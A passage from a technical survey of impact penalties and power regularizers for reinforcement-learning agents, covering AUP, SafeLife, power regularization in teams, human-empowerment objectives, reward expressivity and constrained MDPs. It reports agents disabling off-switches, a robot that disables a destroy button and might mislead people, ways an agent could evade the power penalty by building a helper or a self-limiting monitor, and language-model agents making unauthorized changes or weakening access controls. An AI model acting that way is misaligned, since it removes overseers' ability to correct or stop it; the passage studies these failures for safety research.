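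In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method for interference and side effects. They reused the sushi restaurant and box environments and added one with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. They also built two puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes into places where it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the other environments) per episode.

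| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

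A bonus for being able to return to the start was useless in the coin puzzles. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent lost the bonus whatever it did and had no reason to be careful with the boxes. Adding a baseline to the future-task bonus removed the interference without increasing side effects.

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The approximate method used a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could get from one state to another. It could handle the puzzle, but its agent still caused about one side effect per episode.

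### SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, extended AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells in a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as building grey patterns or removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which the task reward doesn't cover. The side-effect score measures how much the final green cells differ from those that would have been there without the agent.

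A random reward function would have been too hard to learn in such a large world. The team let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning Q-values for this reward and another 3.9 million learning the task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The penalty in this version is an average over auxiliary goals with no scaling term, so these λ values aren't comparable with the λ of 0.67 used in the gridworlds.

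The comparison agent used the same training algorithm with no penalty:

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of the comparison agent's | AUP's task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | somewhat higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

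Turner and colleagues also tried a naive penalty on every difference between the current grid and the starting grid. It prevented more side effects than AUP when the task was to remove red cells or to build among more green cells, but the agent trained with it earned less task reward. When new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered around and usually earned no reward.

One uninformative auxiliary goal can be enough, but some work much better than others. When a random formula for turning the view into a number replaced the autoencoder, AUP helped only slightly or not at all on three of the tasks, but it still cut side effects by 48% on the task with random new cells.

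With a single auxiliary goal, each state has only one attainable value, so any two states can be ranked or tied without weighing one goal against another. SafeLife's best-known result used a single auxiliary goal, so it is weak evidence that adding up many abilities works. The team also tried two, four and eight goals in the easy version of the building task, and performance was poor with more than two. This surprised them, because adding goals had reduced side effects in the gridworlds, and they couldn't explain the difference.

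The team scored the main comparison on the same levels the agents trained on. In separate runs on the easy building task, side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but every AUP setting still caused fewer than the comparison agent. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent's effects on distant parts of the world may not show up in its auxiliary Q-values.

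### Agents built on language models

Research has confirmed that language-model agents commonly cause side effects even when nobody is trying to cause harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 leading models, tested on 201 office tasks, made changes the user hadn't authorized in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Both measure side effects, but neither tests an impact penalty.

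*RLVP* (2026) penalizes agents for breaking specific rules, such as reading a record before changing it or not repeating a request that someone has just refused. On simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained only on the outcome learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules. Adding the penalty brought violations close to zero and kept success rates high. On a harder benchmark, which a small model rarely solved with or without the penalty, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold. This approach works where designers can write down the rules and check them automatically, whereas AUP and relative reachability were meant to avoid having to list every rule.

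In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep AUP's sum of absolute deviations from a baseline action. But they replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers and adjust the penalty strength based on observed losses.

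## How do power regularizers decide whose power counts, and how much?

A regularizer that measures only the agent's own abilities can miss harm to people, such as when a robot keeps the only key to a storeroom. A regularizer that covers several people needs a rule for how much one person's gain can offset another's loss, because the partial order doesn't specify this.

### Penalizing an agent for getting better at its own goal

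In *Reframing Impact* (2019), a series of essays he published online as TurnTrout, Turner shifted his focus from side effects to power. He conjectured that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power. If so, an agent with no reason to gain power would have no reason to cause a catastrophe.

A later essay in the series by TurnTrout starts from a loophole in fixed auxiliary goals. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival, with a reward of 1 for each step the agent is switched on. Money and allies would help the agent survive, so the penalty would usually rise when the agent gained power. But a very capable agent could build a machine that watches it and, whenever it starts to optimize for survival, limits it to the survival prospects it had before. The agent's attainable value for survival would then stay the same while it gained as much power as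 it liked for its real task.

Turner's fix is to make the agent's own reward function, R, the only auxiliary goal. The agent can't become better at earning R without a rise in its measured ability to earn R. He leaves immediate reward out of the measure, so that the agent can collect a reward without a penalty for collecting it. He also counts only gains, so that it can follow a modest plan that leaves it less able to earn R later. The result is

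penalty(s, a) = λ × max(E[V*_R(s′)] − E[V*_R(s″)], 0) / (V*_R(s) − Q*_R(s, ∅)),

where E means the expected value, s′ is the next state after action a, and s″ is the next state after doing nothing. With a single auxiliary goal, as in SafeLife, no two states are incomparable. What completes the ranking is the judgement that the agent's own goal is the only one that counts.

The denominator is what the agent gives up by doing nothing for one step. It keeps the penalty from vanishing when both it and the numerator are small, which is common because a single step of inaction often changes very little. For example, the agent could still disable the off-switch one step later. If neither action brings an immediate reward, the agent's best action has a penalty of about λ, however small the gain in attainable value.

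Turner tested the formula in the off-switch gridworld. A simpler AUP agent disabled the switch and finished the level when λ was 1 or less. With the new formula, the agent did so only when λ was 0.125 or less, because the formula penalized it, before it reached the goal, for following its best plan.

In the five-option example, suppose goal 1 is the agent's own goal. Only gains on goal 1 then count: 2 for A, 4 for B, 45 for D and nothing for C. (The denominator is the same for every option, so it only rescales λ and we can set it to 1.) The agent picks D until λ reaches about 2.09. Above that, it picks C however large λ becomes, even though C is the only option that ranks below doing nothing in terms of ability. C brings a task reward of 6, and the formula doesn't penalize what the agent destroys.

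Critics of the proposal made much the same complaint about side effects. If an AI system were rewarded for designing viruses in a laboratory, letting one escape could start a pandemic without making the system any better at designing viruses, so the penalty would be zero, yet the system would be penalized for reading a biology textbook. Turner agreed that the formula was wildly unsuitable for problems like SafeLife. He replied that sufficiently intelligent systems may do most of their harm by seeking power, and that solving power-seeking and side effects together requires being able to solve power-seeking.

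The critics also doubted that the formula measures power. An agent that plans perfectly in a predictable world already includes next week's takeover of a factory in the value it can attain today. Carrying out the takeover then counts as ordinary progress on its plan, all of which the formula penalizes. On this view, the agent will either optimize its reward or do nothing, depending on λ, with little in between. Turner answered that a factory owner can sensibly ask a manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without increasing production capacity. That leaves open whether repairing a broken machine or making the staff work longer hours increases capacity. He accepted that these were good questions and that his equations didn't work as well as he had hoped, but still thought there was a workable idea behind them.

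He also agreed that nobody had tested the formula thoroughly. The off-switch gridworld can't show whether an agent would do something useful without gaining power. One critic suggested an environment where the agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do the same while taking over the world, or do nothing. For some range of λ, a good regularizer should make the agent plate the strawberry without taking over the world, instead of switching it straight from takeover to doing nothing.

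Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, described how an agent could use the formula's baseline to avoid the penalty, though Turner credits someone named Ofer with pointing out the problem first. The agent builds a helper agent to pursue R and then does nothing itself, which is never penalized. Building the helper should raise the attainable value, but the first agent can program it to cancel the difference. If the helper is finished on time, it holds its maker back for one turn before pursuing R, and if it is finished a turn late, it starts immediately. The expected value is then the same whether the first agent keeps building or pauses for a turn. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can manipulate its attainable value.

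Turner has since added a note to the essay warning that it treats reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception about how training works. He had been excited that AUP needs no information about human values. Krakovna was more doubtful, and told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both independent of human values and useful in the way we want. She credited the point to safety researcher Rohin Shah.

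### Limiting what teammates could do to the agent

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, look at power from the other side. They study teams of agents in which one member's failure could ruin the result for everyone. An assembly line is efficient, for example, but it stops if any worker stops. Their measure of the power that agent j has over agent i is

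power of j over i = i's expected return if everyone follows their policies − i's expected return if j takes the worst action for i at this step.

After that one bad action, j goes back to its normal policy. Only the difference between j's actions matters, so if every action open to j costs i 10 points, j has no power over i. Each agent then maximizes

objective for i = i's task return − λ × the sum over time of its teammates' average power over i.

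In the paper's example game, a player can choose an action that earns 3 points but lets the other player reduce this to 0, or one that earns 2 points, which the other player can't reduce. The regularized values of these actions are 3 − 3λ and 2, so the player should choose the second when λ is above 1/3.

The objective has to apply in every situation, including ones the agents would never reach if everyone behaved as planned. If it penalized power only at the start, the agents would have no further reason for caution after a teammate failed, and they would respond to the failure by relying on that teammate more. Li and Dennis prove that every finite game has a set of policies from which no agent can improve its regularized objective by changing only its own policy.

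Two methods regularize power during training. Sample Based Power Regularization (SBPR) makes a teammate act against the agent with probability λ at each step, so the agent learns from the damage. Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation (PRIM) calculates the possible damage at each step and subtracts λ times that damage from the reward. PRIM gives a steadier signal when λ is small, but it needs a simulator that can replay a step with a different action.

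Both methods found the best actions in two small games, one a larger version of the game above and the other about dividing coins among four agents. The main tests used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two agents make soup. One can fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and mixing them ruins the soup. Each agent has a distant private pot, and they share a nearer one. In 105 steps, they can make 9 soups if one of them uses the shared pot, but this lets the other agent spoil its soup. They can make 8 if both use their private pots and 7 if they work as an assembly line.

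In a second version the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that costs 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.25 in the kitchen and 0.0001 in the chemical version. The table gives averages over five training runs, with power listed separately for each of the two agents it threatens:

| Training method | Kitchen: task reward | Kitchen: power | Explosion: task reward | Explosion: power |
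|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 | 104.7 | 140,000 and 242,000 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 and 71 | 105.0 | 297,000 and 78,000 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 and 77 | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

(Power can exceed the task reward because it adds up over steps, and the same soup may be at risk on many of them.)

PRIM lost about 10% of the task reward in both versions, but it reduced power by about 60% in the kitchen and removed almost all the risk of an explosion. SBPR did well in the kitchen but left a very large amount of power in the chemical version, where an adversarial action occurred only once in 10,000 steps during training. Its results there also varied a lot between runs and required a lot of tuning.

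These results concern how vulnerable an agent is to its teammates and don't show that the agent itself has little power. An agent that controls everything and can't be harmed by anyone has no penalty. The robot with the only storeroom key might even reduce its penalty by locking out people who could interfere with its work. By this definition, a supervisor with an off-switch also has power over the agent, so including the supervisor among the teammates would give the agent a reason to get rid of the switch.

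Averaging over teammates is another judgement that the partial order doesn't determine. If one teammate could make the agent lose 10 points and another could make it lose none, the average is 5, the same as if each could make it lose 5. A designer trying to avoid a single point of failure would want to tell these cases apart. Li and Dennis leave finding a better rule to future work, along with attacks that last more than one step.

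### Adding up the power of people

A regularizer can instead measure human power directly and reward the agent for preserving or increasing it. Heitzig and Potham proposed such an objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a very similar one from a list of axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The AI system, which they call a robot, considers many goals that people might have and estimates how well people could achieve each one, rather than trying to learn what they actually want.

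The 2026 version builds up the objective in four steps:

| What it measures | Formula | What the designer decides |
|---|---|---|
| One person's capability for one goal | C = the probability that the person reaches the goal, discounted for delay | How much delay matters |
| One person's power | I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over goals | ζ > 1 favours reliability |
| Everyone's power now | P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people | ξ > 0 favours equality |
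| Everyone's power in the long run | L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ × 2^(−ηP))^ρ], with the inner sum over time | η > 0 favours steady power, and ρ > 0 favours certainty |

Unlike attainable value, capability depends on what the person would probably do rather than on the best possible policy, so a lottery ticket adds almost nothing to someone's power. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham also assumed that people plan for the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out, which gives the robot a reason to make binding promises. The 2026 paper takes a model of human behaviour as given and doesn't require this pessimism.

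Each step in calculating the present score P is strictly increasing in the result of the previous step, so P rises whenever a change makes someone more capable of at least one goal and nobody less capable of any. The parameters matter for changes that dominance can't rank because they increase some capabilities and reduce others.

Suppose a person has two possible goals. In one situation she has a 50% chance of achieving whichever goal she chooses. In another she has an 80% chance for the first goal and a 10% chance for the second. Dominance doesn't rank these situations. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, the sums are 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, so she has more power in the second, although her chances add up to less. The formula assigns more power to a few dependable abilities than to many uncertain ones.

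Between people, the preference is reversed. Someone who can choose among k goals and be sure of achieving any of them has log₂ k bits of power. With ξ = 1, that person contributes 1/k to the sum in the third row, which the robot tries to make small. Two people with 4 goals each give 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one of them drops to 3 goals, the other needs more than 6 for the sum to fall below 0.5, since 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5. If one drops to 2, that person alone contributes 0.5, so no gain for the other can bring the sum back down to 0.5.

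Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that if someone is about to lose their last choice between two sure goals, gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 other people in the same position can't make up for that loss, however large the gains. That limit is one other person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. A larger group can outweigh the loss. For example, at ξ = 1, two others who start with 2 goals each would need to end up with more than 4 each.

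The robot treats uncertainty like inequality. This example sets η and ρ to 1 as well, and looks only at the moment when the outcome is known. If a plan has an even chance of leaving one person with 2 sure goals or 8, the robot averages 1/2 and 1/8 and ranks the plan level with a guarantee of 3.2 goals. It would therefore prefer to guarantee her 4, even if the 8 were a million.

The aversion to inequality between people is assumed as an axiom rather than derived from the others. Those include ordinary conditions such as continuity, and a requirement that the ranking not change when the same delay is added to every goal. For time and uncertainty, the axioms allow formulas that are neutral towards variation, favour it or avoid it. Heitzig and Potham chose the kind that avoids it because they want the robot to smooth out power over time and reduce uncertainty.

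The 2026 results about behaviour come mostly from proofs about very small models. A robot that uses this objective would limit the number of options it offers to people who make mistakes, because having too many makes it harder to pick the right one. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and delay matters little, the robot would ask for confirmation once before obeying. It would usually divide resources equally between two people.

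The results for off-switches are less reassuring. In one model, a person can do more with the robot's help than without it, and may press a button that pauses the robot or one that destroys it. In a simulation, the person's baseline power was 100 with help and 90 without. The robot left the pause button working if the person's chance of pressing it at any given step was below about 1 in 11. It disabled the destroy button unless the person was very unlikely to use it, because destruction would permanently end the robot's help.

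Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this, and they aren't sure it is undesirable when it increases human power. They acknowledge that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps, since the objective doesn't count the robot's own power. The robot might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help them coordinate. The score depends on how the designer lists the possible goals, so splitting one goal into many variants can distort it, much as adding patterns of shards to a model changes relative reachability. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

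### One person's gain at another's loss

Suppose an AI agent can reorganize a shared workshop so that Anna can reliably achieve 16 goals instead of 4, while Ben can achieve 3 instead of 4. A dominance ordering of the two people's abilities can't rank this change, because Anna gains and Ben loses.

Turner's own-reward penalty depends only on whether the new layout makes the agent better at its own task, so Anna's and Ben's power doesn't count. Li and Dennis's penalty would rise if Anna could now do more to spoil the agent's work, and it might fall if Ben could do less. Neither penalty would change if Ben lost abilities that had nothing to do with the agent's reward.

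Only Heitzig and Potham's objective weighs Anna's gain against Ben's loss, and the result depends on ξ. The table shows whether reorganizing the workshop raises or lowers the combined power score P, both for this case and for one where Ben drops to 2 goals:

| Change | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna 4 to 16, Ben 4 to 3 | raises P | raises P | lowers P |
| Anna 4 to 16, Ben 4 to 2 | raises P | lowers P | lowers P |

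The robot chooses actions with probabilities that rise with their long-run scores, so a lower score makes reorganizing the workshop less likely but doesn't forbid it. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham recommended a ξ of at least 1, to protect a person's last bit of power. Their 2026 axioms require only that ξ be above 0, so every column of the table is allowed.

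## Does an optimizer need a single number?

Every penalty and regularizer described so far produces a single number, because common learning algorithms need one. At each state, these algorithms look for the action with the highest value, and if each action instead has a list of values for different goals, there may be no highest-ranked action. But an agent could choose without a single number by taking any option that no other option dominates, which only requires comparing the lists goal by goal.

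In reinforcement learning, the stronger claim appears as the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of one numerical reward. Economists and computer scientists have since learned much about when it is true.

### What a score adds to a partial order

Any two numbers can be compared, so a numerical score ranks or ties every pair of states, including pairs that a partial order leaves unranked.

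The five options in the earlier example make ten pairs. Dominance ranks five of them: A above N and C, N above C, and D above B and C. It leaves A and B, A and D, N and B, N and D, and B and C unranked. Like the averages discussed earlier, a weighted sum with positive weights keeps all five dominance rankings, but the weights settle the other five pairs:

| Weights on goals 1, 2 and 3 | Ranking by total, highest first |
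|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | D, A, B, N, C |
| 10, 1, 1 | D, B, A, N, C |
| 1, 1000, 1 | A, N, D, C, B |

Every pair of states that the partial order leaves unranked is ranked one way in one row and the opposite way in another. Giving incomparable states equal scores doesn't work either because, as explained earlier, incomparable doesn't mean equal.

Small improvements also affect ties and incomparability differently. If B and N were tied, raising B's value for goal 1 from 9 to 9.1 would put B ahead. But they are incomparable, and they remain so after this improvement because B still has the lower value for goal 2.

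### Agreement among utility functions

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of a single utility function. One of these conditions, completeness, requires the person to prefer one of any two lotteries or consider them equally good. Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational people, and his *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) developed a parallel theory without it.

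Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that an incomplete preference can be represented exactly by a set U of utility functions:

p is at least as good as q ⇔ for every u in U, the expected value of u under p is at least as high as under q.

When there are finitely many outcomes, this holds if the preference meets four conditions:

- Every lottery is at least as good as itself.
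- The preference is transitive.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare (independence).
- A ranking that holds all along a sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit (continuity).

The unanimous ordering of power has this form if we treat the state an agent ends up in as the outcome and the attainable value for each goal as a utility function. This extends the ordering to actions with uncertain results. For example, a coin toss between options A and C has expected attainable values of 5.5, 5 and 5 for the three goals, so it dominates doing nothing, even though doing nothing dominates C.

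In a correction to his original paper, Aumann (1964) acknowledged that one of his theorems was false as stated. The theorem does hold when a finite number of linear functions define the preference, which covers any finite list of auxiliary goals.

The set U isn't completely unique. For instance, adding the average of two of its utility functions doesn't change the ordering of lotteries, because if both functions rank one lottery above another, so does their average. But adding a goal that combines two others can change comparisons of power. Suppose an agent in state x can earn 1 on either of two goals, but only by earning 0 on the other, while an agent in state y can earn 0.9 on both at once. State x dominates y because its attainable value is higher on each goal. If the designer adds a third goal that rewards the sum of the other two, its attainable value is 1 from x and 1.8 from y, so the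 states become incomparable.

The majority ordering needs a different representation because it can cycle. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) covers preferences that satisfy independence but need not be transitive or continuous. It follows earlier work in which one lottery is at least as good as another if every utility function in some coalition ranks it at least as high. Under majority rule, any group of more than half the goals is such a coalition.

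### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. When every pair is comparable, the two are equivalent. In the five-option example, A and D are both maximal in ability, but neither is optimal, because they are incomparable.

A finite set of options always has at least one maximal option. The agent can find one by starting with any option and repeatedly moving to one that dominates it, until no option dominates the current one. It can also discard N, B and C without using weights. But to decide between A and D, it has to pick arbitrarily, apply a further rule or ask someone.

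Keeping every maximal option can also require a lot of memory. Suppose an agent passes 20 forks and at each one chooses to earn points for either goal 1 or goal 2. The first fork is worth 1 point, the second 2, the third 4, and so on, doubling each time. Every route earns the same total, so a route that earns more for one goal earns less for the other. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, different maximal results. With a weighted sum, the agent would only need to remember the best total at each fork.

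In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) asked when an agent can have an optimal policy without a reward function. A policy is optimal in their sense if it is at least as good as every other policy from every situation the agent could reach. They proved that such a policy exists in any problem with finitely many steps, actions and observations if the preference is transitive, ranks or ties every pair of lotteries, and satisfies a weaker form of independence. This form allows mixing two lotteries with a third to turn a strict preference between them into a tie, but not to reverse their ranking.

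Being able to compare every pair isn't enough. In a simplified version of their counterexample, a coin is tossed before the agent can press a button. Judged from before the toss, fewer presses are better, but once the coin has landed on heads, more presses are better, so no policy is optimal at both points.

Their results also include preferences that meet the conditions but that no reward function can express. One example is a rule that compares policies by one criterion, such as safety, and uses another, such as speed, only to break ties. If speed has any positive value in an expected sum of rewards, it outweighs a small enough chance of an accident, whereas under the tie-breaking rule it never does. An optimal policy still exists, so an optimizer doesn't need a single number to have one.

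But Colaço Carr and his co-authors assume that every pair can be compared, and their theorem doesn't hold when some pairs can't be. For example, A and D are incomparable, so a problem that consists of one choice between them has no optimal policy.

### Which orders can a reward express?

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some partial orders of policies, even in a tiny environment, no Markov reward function agrees with every comparison the order makes. A Markov reward can depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier.

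In one of their counterexamples, the agent should choose a different action in each of two states. Imagine that it always walks through two rooms and pulls lever 1 or lever 2 in each. Write 12 for the policy of pulling lever 1 in the first room and lever 2 in the second. The designer ranks policies 12 and 21 above 11 and 22, and makes no other comparisons. Since the agent's choices don't affect which rooms it visits, the value of each policy is a contribution from the first room plus a contribution from the second. This means that

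V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22),

because each side includes both levers in both rooms. If 12 and 21 were each worth more than 11 and 22, the left side would have to be larger. So no Markov reward gives the designer's ranking. (Abel and his co-authors also require 12 and 21 to have equal values, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses another of their counterexamples, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can make one better than the other, because both lead to the same behaviour.

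Abel and colleagues also found these failures in randomly generated sets of acceptable policies. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they checked whether any reward could make exactly the policies in a set optimal. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no such reward, and the proportion of these sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give an efficient method, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

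The lever example, though, only rules out a single-number reward that doesn't depend on history. It doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because a reward with memory could give the agent 1 in the second room for pulling a different lever from before.

The result also has little bearing on incomparability. Abel and his co-authors count a reward as expressing a partial order if it gets all the ranked pairs right, however it treats the unranked ones. Such a reward still ranks or ties every unranked pair. The designer can use the partial order to rule out rewards, but the agent that receives the chosen reward can't tell which of the reward's comparisons came from the order.

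Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward can't. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some list of Markov rewards characterizes it. In the lever example, a designer could count how often the agent pulls each lever and require at least one pull of each. Only 12 and 21 meet both minimums. An algorithm may enforce such minimums by turning them back into weights, called Lagrange multipliers, but the designer doesn't have to choose those weights in advance.

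### Learning from pairwise comparisons

A designer can ask people to compare two outcomes at a time instead of writing a reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair of outcomes a preference margin, M(x, y), which is positive if x is better, negative if y is better and zero if the person is indifferent. Swapping the outcomes reverses the sign. A policy is optimal if its average margin against every other policy is at least zero.

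This allows cyclic preferences. In the earlier majority cycle, choosing P, Q and R with equal probability gives an average margin of zero against each state, so the random choice is optimal even though no single state is.

For problems that continue indefinitely, the team proves that some optimal policy depends only on the present state, provided that every fixed policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states. A linear program can find such a policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. The problem is therefore in the same complexity class as ordinary reinforcement learning with a known environment, although it is more general. A faster approximate method also worked in tests that required neural networks. So long-term planning can remain tractable without a single score per outcome.

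The method still needs a number for every pair and has no separate way to mark two options as incomparable. A designer could enter 0 for incomparable pairs and 1 when the first option dominates the second. In a one-off choice among the five options, A, D and any random mixture of the two would then be optimal. So the method would find the maximal options and treat them as equally good.

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person comparing two courses of action prefer either one, call them equally good or call them incomparable. The learner then tries to infer several hidden utilities, one per objective, that would explain the answers.

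Their model gives each answer a score and makes answers with higher scores more likely:

- Preferring the first option scores half the sum of its advantages over the second, and preferring the second scores minus that amount.
- Indifference has a fixed score, α.
- Incomparability scores γ × spread + β, where the spread measures how much the advantages differ from one objective to another.

The probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the total for all four answers. Suppose that a person's utilities are the attainable values in the five-option example, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. The model then predicts these answers:

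| Comparison | Prefers the option to N | Prefers N | Indifferent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with N | 47% | 2% | 29% | 21% |
| B with N | 19% | 3% | 19% | 60% |
| D with N | 98% | about 0% | about 0% | 2% |

The model detects the conflict in B but almost always ranks D above N, although the two are strictly incomparable. The spread depends on the sizes of the advantages and not on whether any are negative, so D's loss of 0.1 has little effect. With γ = 0.65, the most likely answer for D would be "incomparable", but it would also be "incomparable" if D had gained 0.1 on goal 2 instead of losing it. The model therefore doesn't reproduce dominance when losses are small.

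Drago and colleagues also prove that incomparability makes learning harder. With two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases can have a convex training loss, so a standard optimizer may return a solution that isn't the best one. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data.

Even unlimited data wouldn't reveal all the utilities. With two objectives, the learner can recover them except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities are consistent with the same answers. The learner can always recover the sum of the utilities, but the guarantees about individual objectives become vacuous when there are more than three.

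This is less of a problem for an impact penalty with known auxiliary goals, because the agent can estimate the attainable value for each goal directly instead of inferring it from people's answers. It matters more if people supply the partial order.

The method aims to find a Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one objective without being worse on another. Its guarantees cover policies that maximize some weighted sum of the learned utilities. The agent therefore still maximizes a single number for each set of weights, but it can try many sets and leave open the choice among the resulting policies.

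## What happens when the ordering is used as a constraint?

A constraint limits which policies the agent may choose, and the agent maximizes task reward among those. The designer no longer needs to subtract a penalty or set λ, but still has to decide how to treat incomparable changes.

The strict constraint caps the expected attainable value for every goal at the baseline:

expected V*_g ≤ baseline V*_g, for every goal g.

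An outcome that is incomparable with the baseline violates the strict constraint because it exceeds the cap for at least one goal. The lenient constraint forbids only outcomes that dominate the baseline, so it allows every incomparable outcome. Both constraints suit a designer who worries about the agent gaining power, but one who worries about side effects would use the baseline as a minimum instead of a maximum.

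Applied to one option at a time, the two constraints treat the earlier example like this:

| Option | Task reward | Values for goals 1, 2, 3 | Strict constraint | Lenient constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, do nothing | 0 | 5, 5, 5 | allowed | allowed |
| A, modest gain | 10 | 7, 6, 5 | forbidden | forbidden |
| B, trade | 12 | 9, 3, 5 | forbidden | allowed |
| C, loss | 6 | 4, 4, 5 | allowed | allowed |
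| D, huge gain with a tiny loss | 100 | 50, 4.9, 5 | forbidden | allowed |

The lenient constraint bans only A, so the agent picks D, as it would with no constraint. Under the strict constraint, it picks C, the only option that leaves it less powerful than doing nothing would.

The two constraints differ more as goals are added. With ten goals whose values rise or fall independently, as in the earlier calculation, the strict constraint allows about 1 action in 1,024, while the lenient one forbids about 1 in 1,024.

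### Why the strict constraint is easier to solve

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all lists of values in which the value for goal 1 is at most 5. The strict constraint requires a list to lie in one such half-space for each goal, so the allowed region is an intersection of half-spaces. The region is therefore convex, meaning that any weighted average of two allowed lists is also allowed.

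The lenient constraint only requires a list to be below the baseline for at least one goal, or equal to it for all of them. Apart from the baseline itself, the allowed region is a union of half-spaces, and it generally isn't convex. Suppose the agent also has a mirror image of B, with values 3, 9 and 5. Neither B nor its mirror image dominates doing nothing, but a coin toss between them does, with expected values of 6, 6 and 5.

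Because it is convex and has flat boundaries, the strict constraint fits a standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, which adds caps on expected costs to the ordinary model. Let x(s, a) be how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The problem is then to

maximize Σ x(s, a) × r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) × c_g(s, a) ≤ 0 for every goal g,

where r is the task reward and c_g(s, a) is the expected change in attainable value for goal g when the agent takes action a instead of doing nothing. Further equations make the visits consistent with how the world moves from state to state. Because attainable value doesn't depend on the agent's plans, the designer can calculate it once for each state and goal and treat it as a fixed number. Everything is then linear in x, and an ordinary linear program can find the best policy.

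In *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Jiang and Ye (2024) use this formulation for an agent that doesn't know the rewards, costs or transition probabilities in advance. The allowed policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, and at least one corner is optimal. Their algorithm solves the linear program repeatedly as data comes in. For a given problem, the amount of data it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, whereas earlier worst-case guarantees grow with 1/ε².

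In earlier work on side effects, Turner and colleagues were wary of constrained decision processes because listing every constraint is as hard as writing a complete reward function. Capping attainable value avoids part of this difficulty, since the limits come from the baseline and the designer only has to choose the goals.

The lenient constraint is still tractable if it applies once, to the expected outcome of the whole policy. The designer can solve a separate linear program for each goal, requiring that goal to end up below the baseline, and keep the best result. If the constraint applies separately at 20 decision points with three goals, however, there are 3²⁰ combinations to consider, about 3.5 billion.

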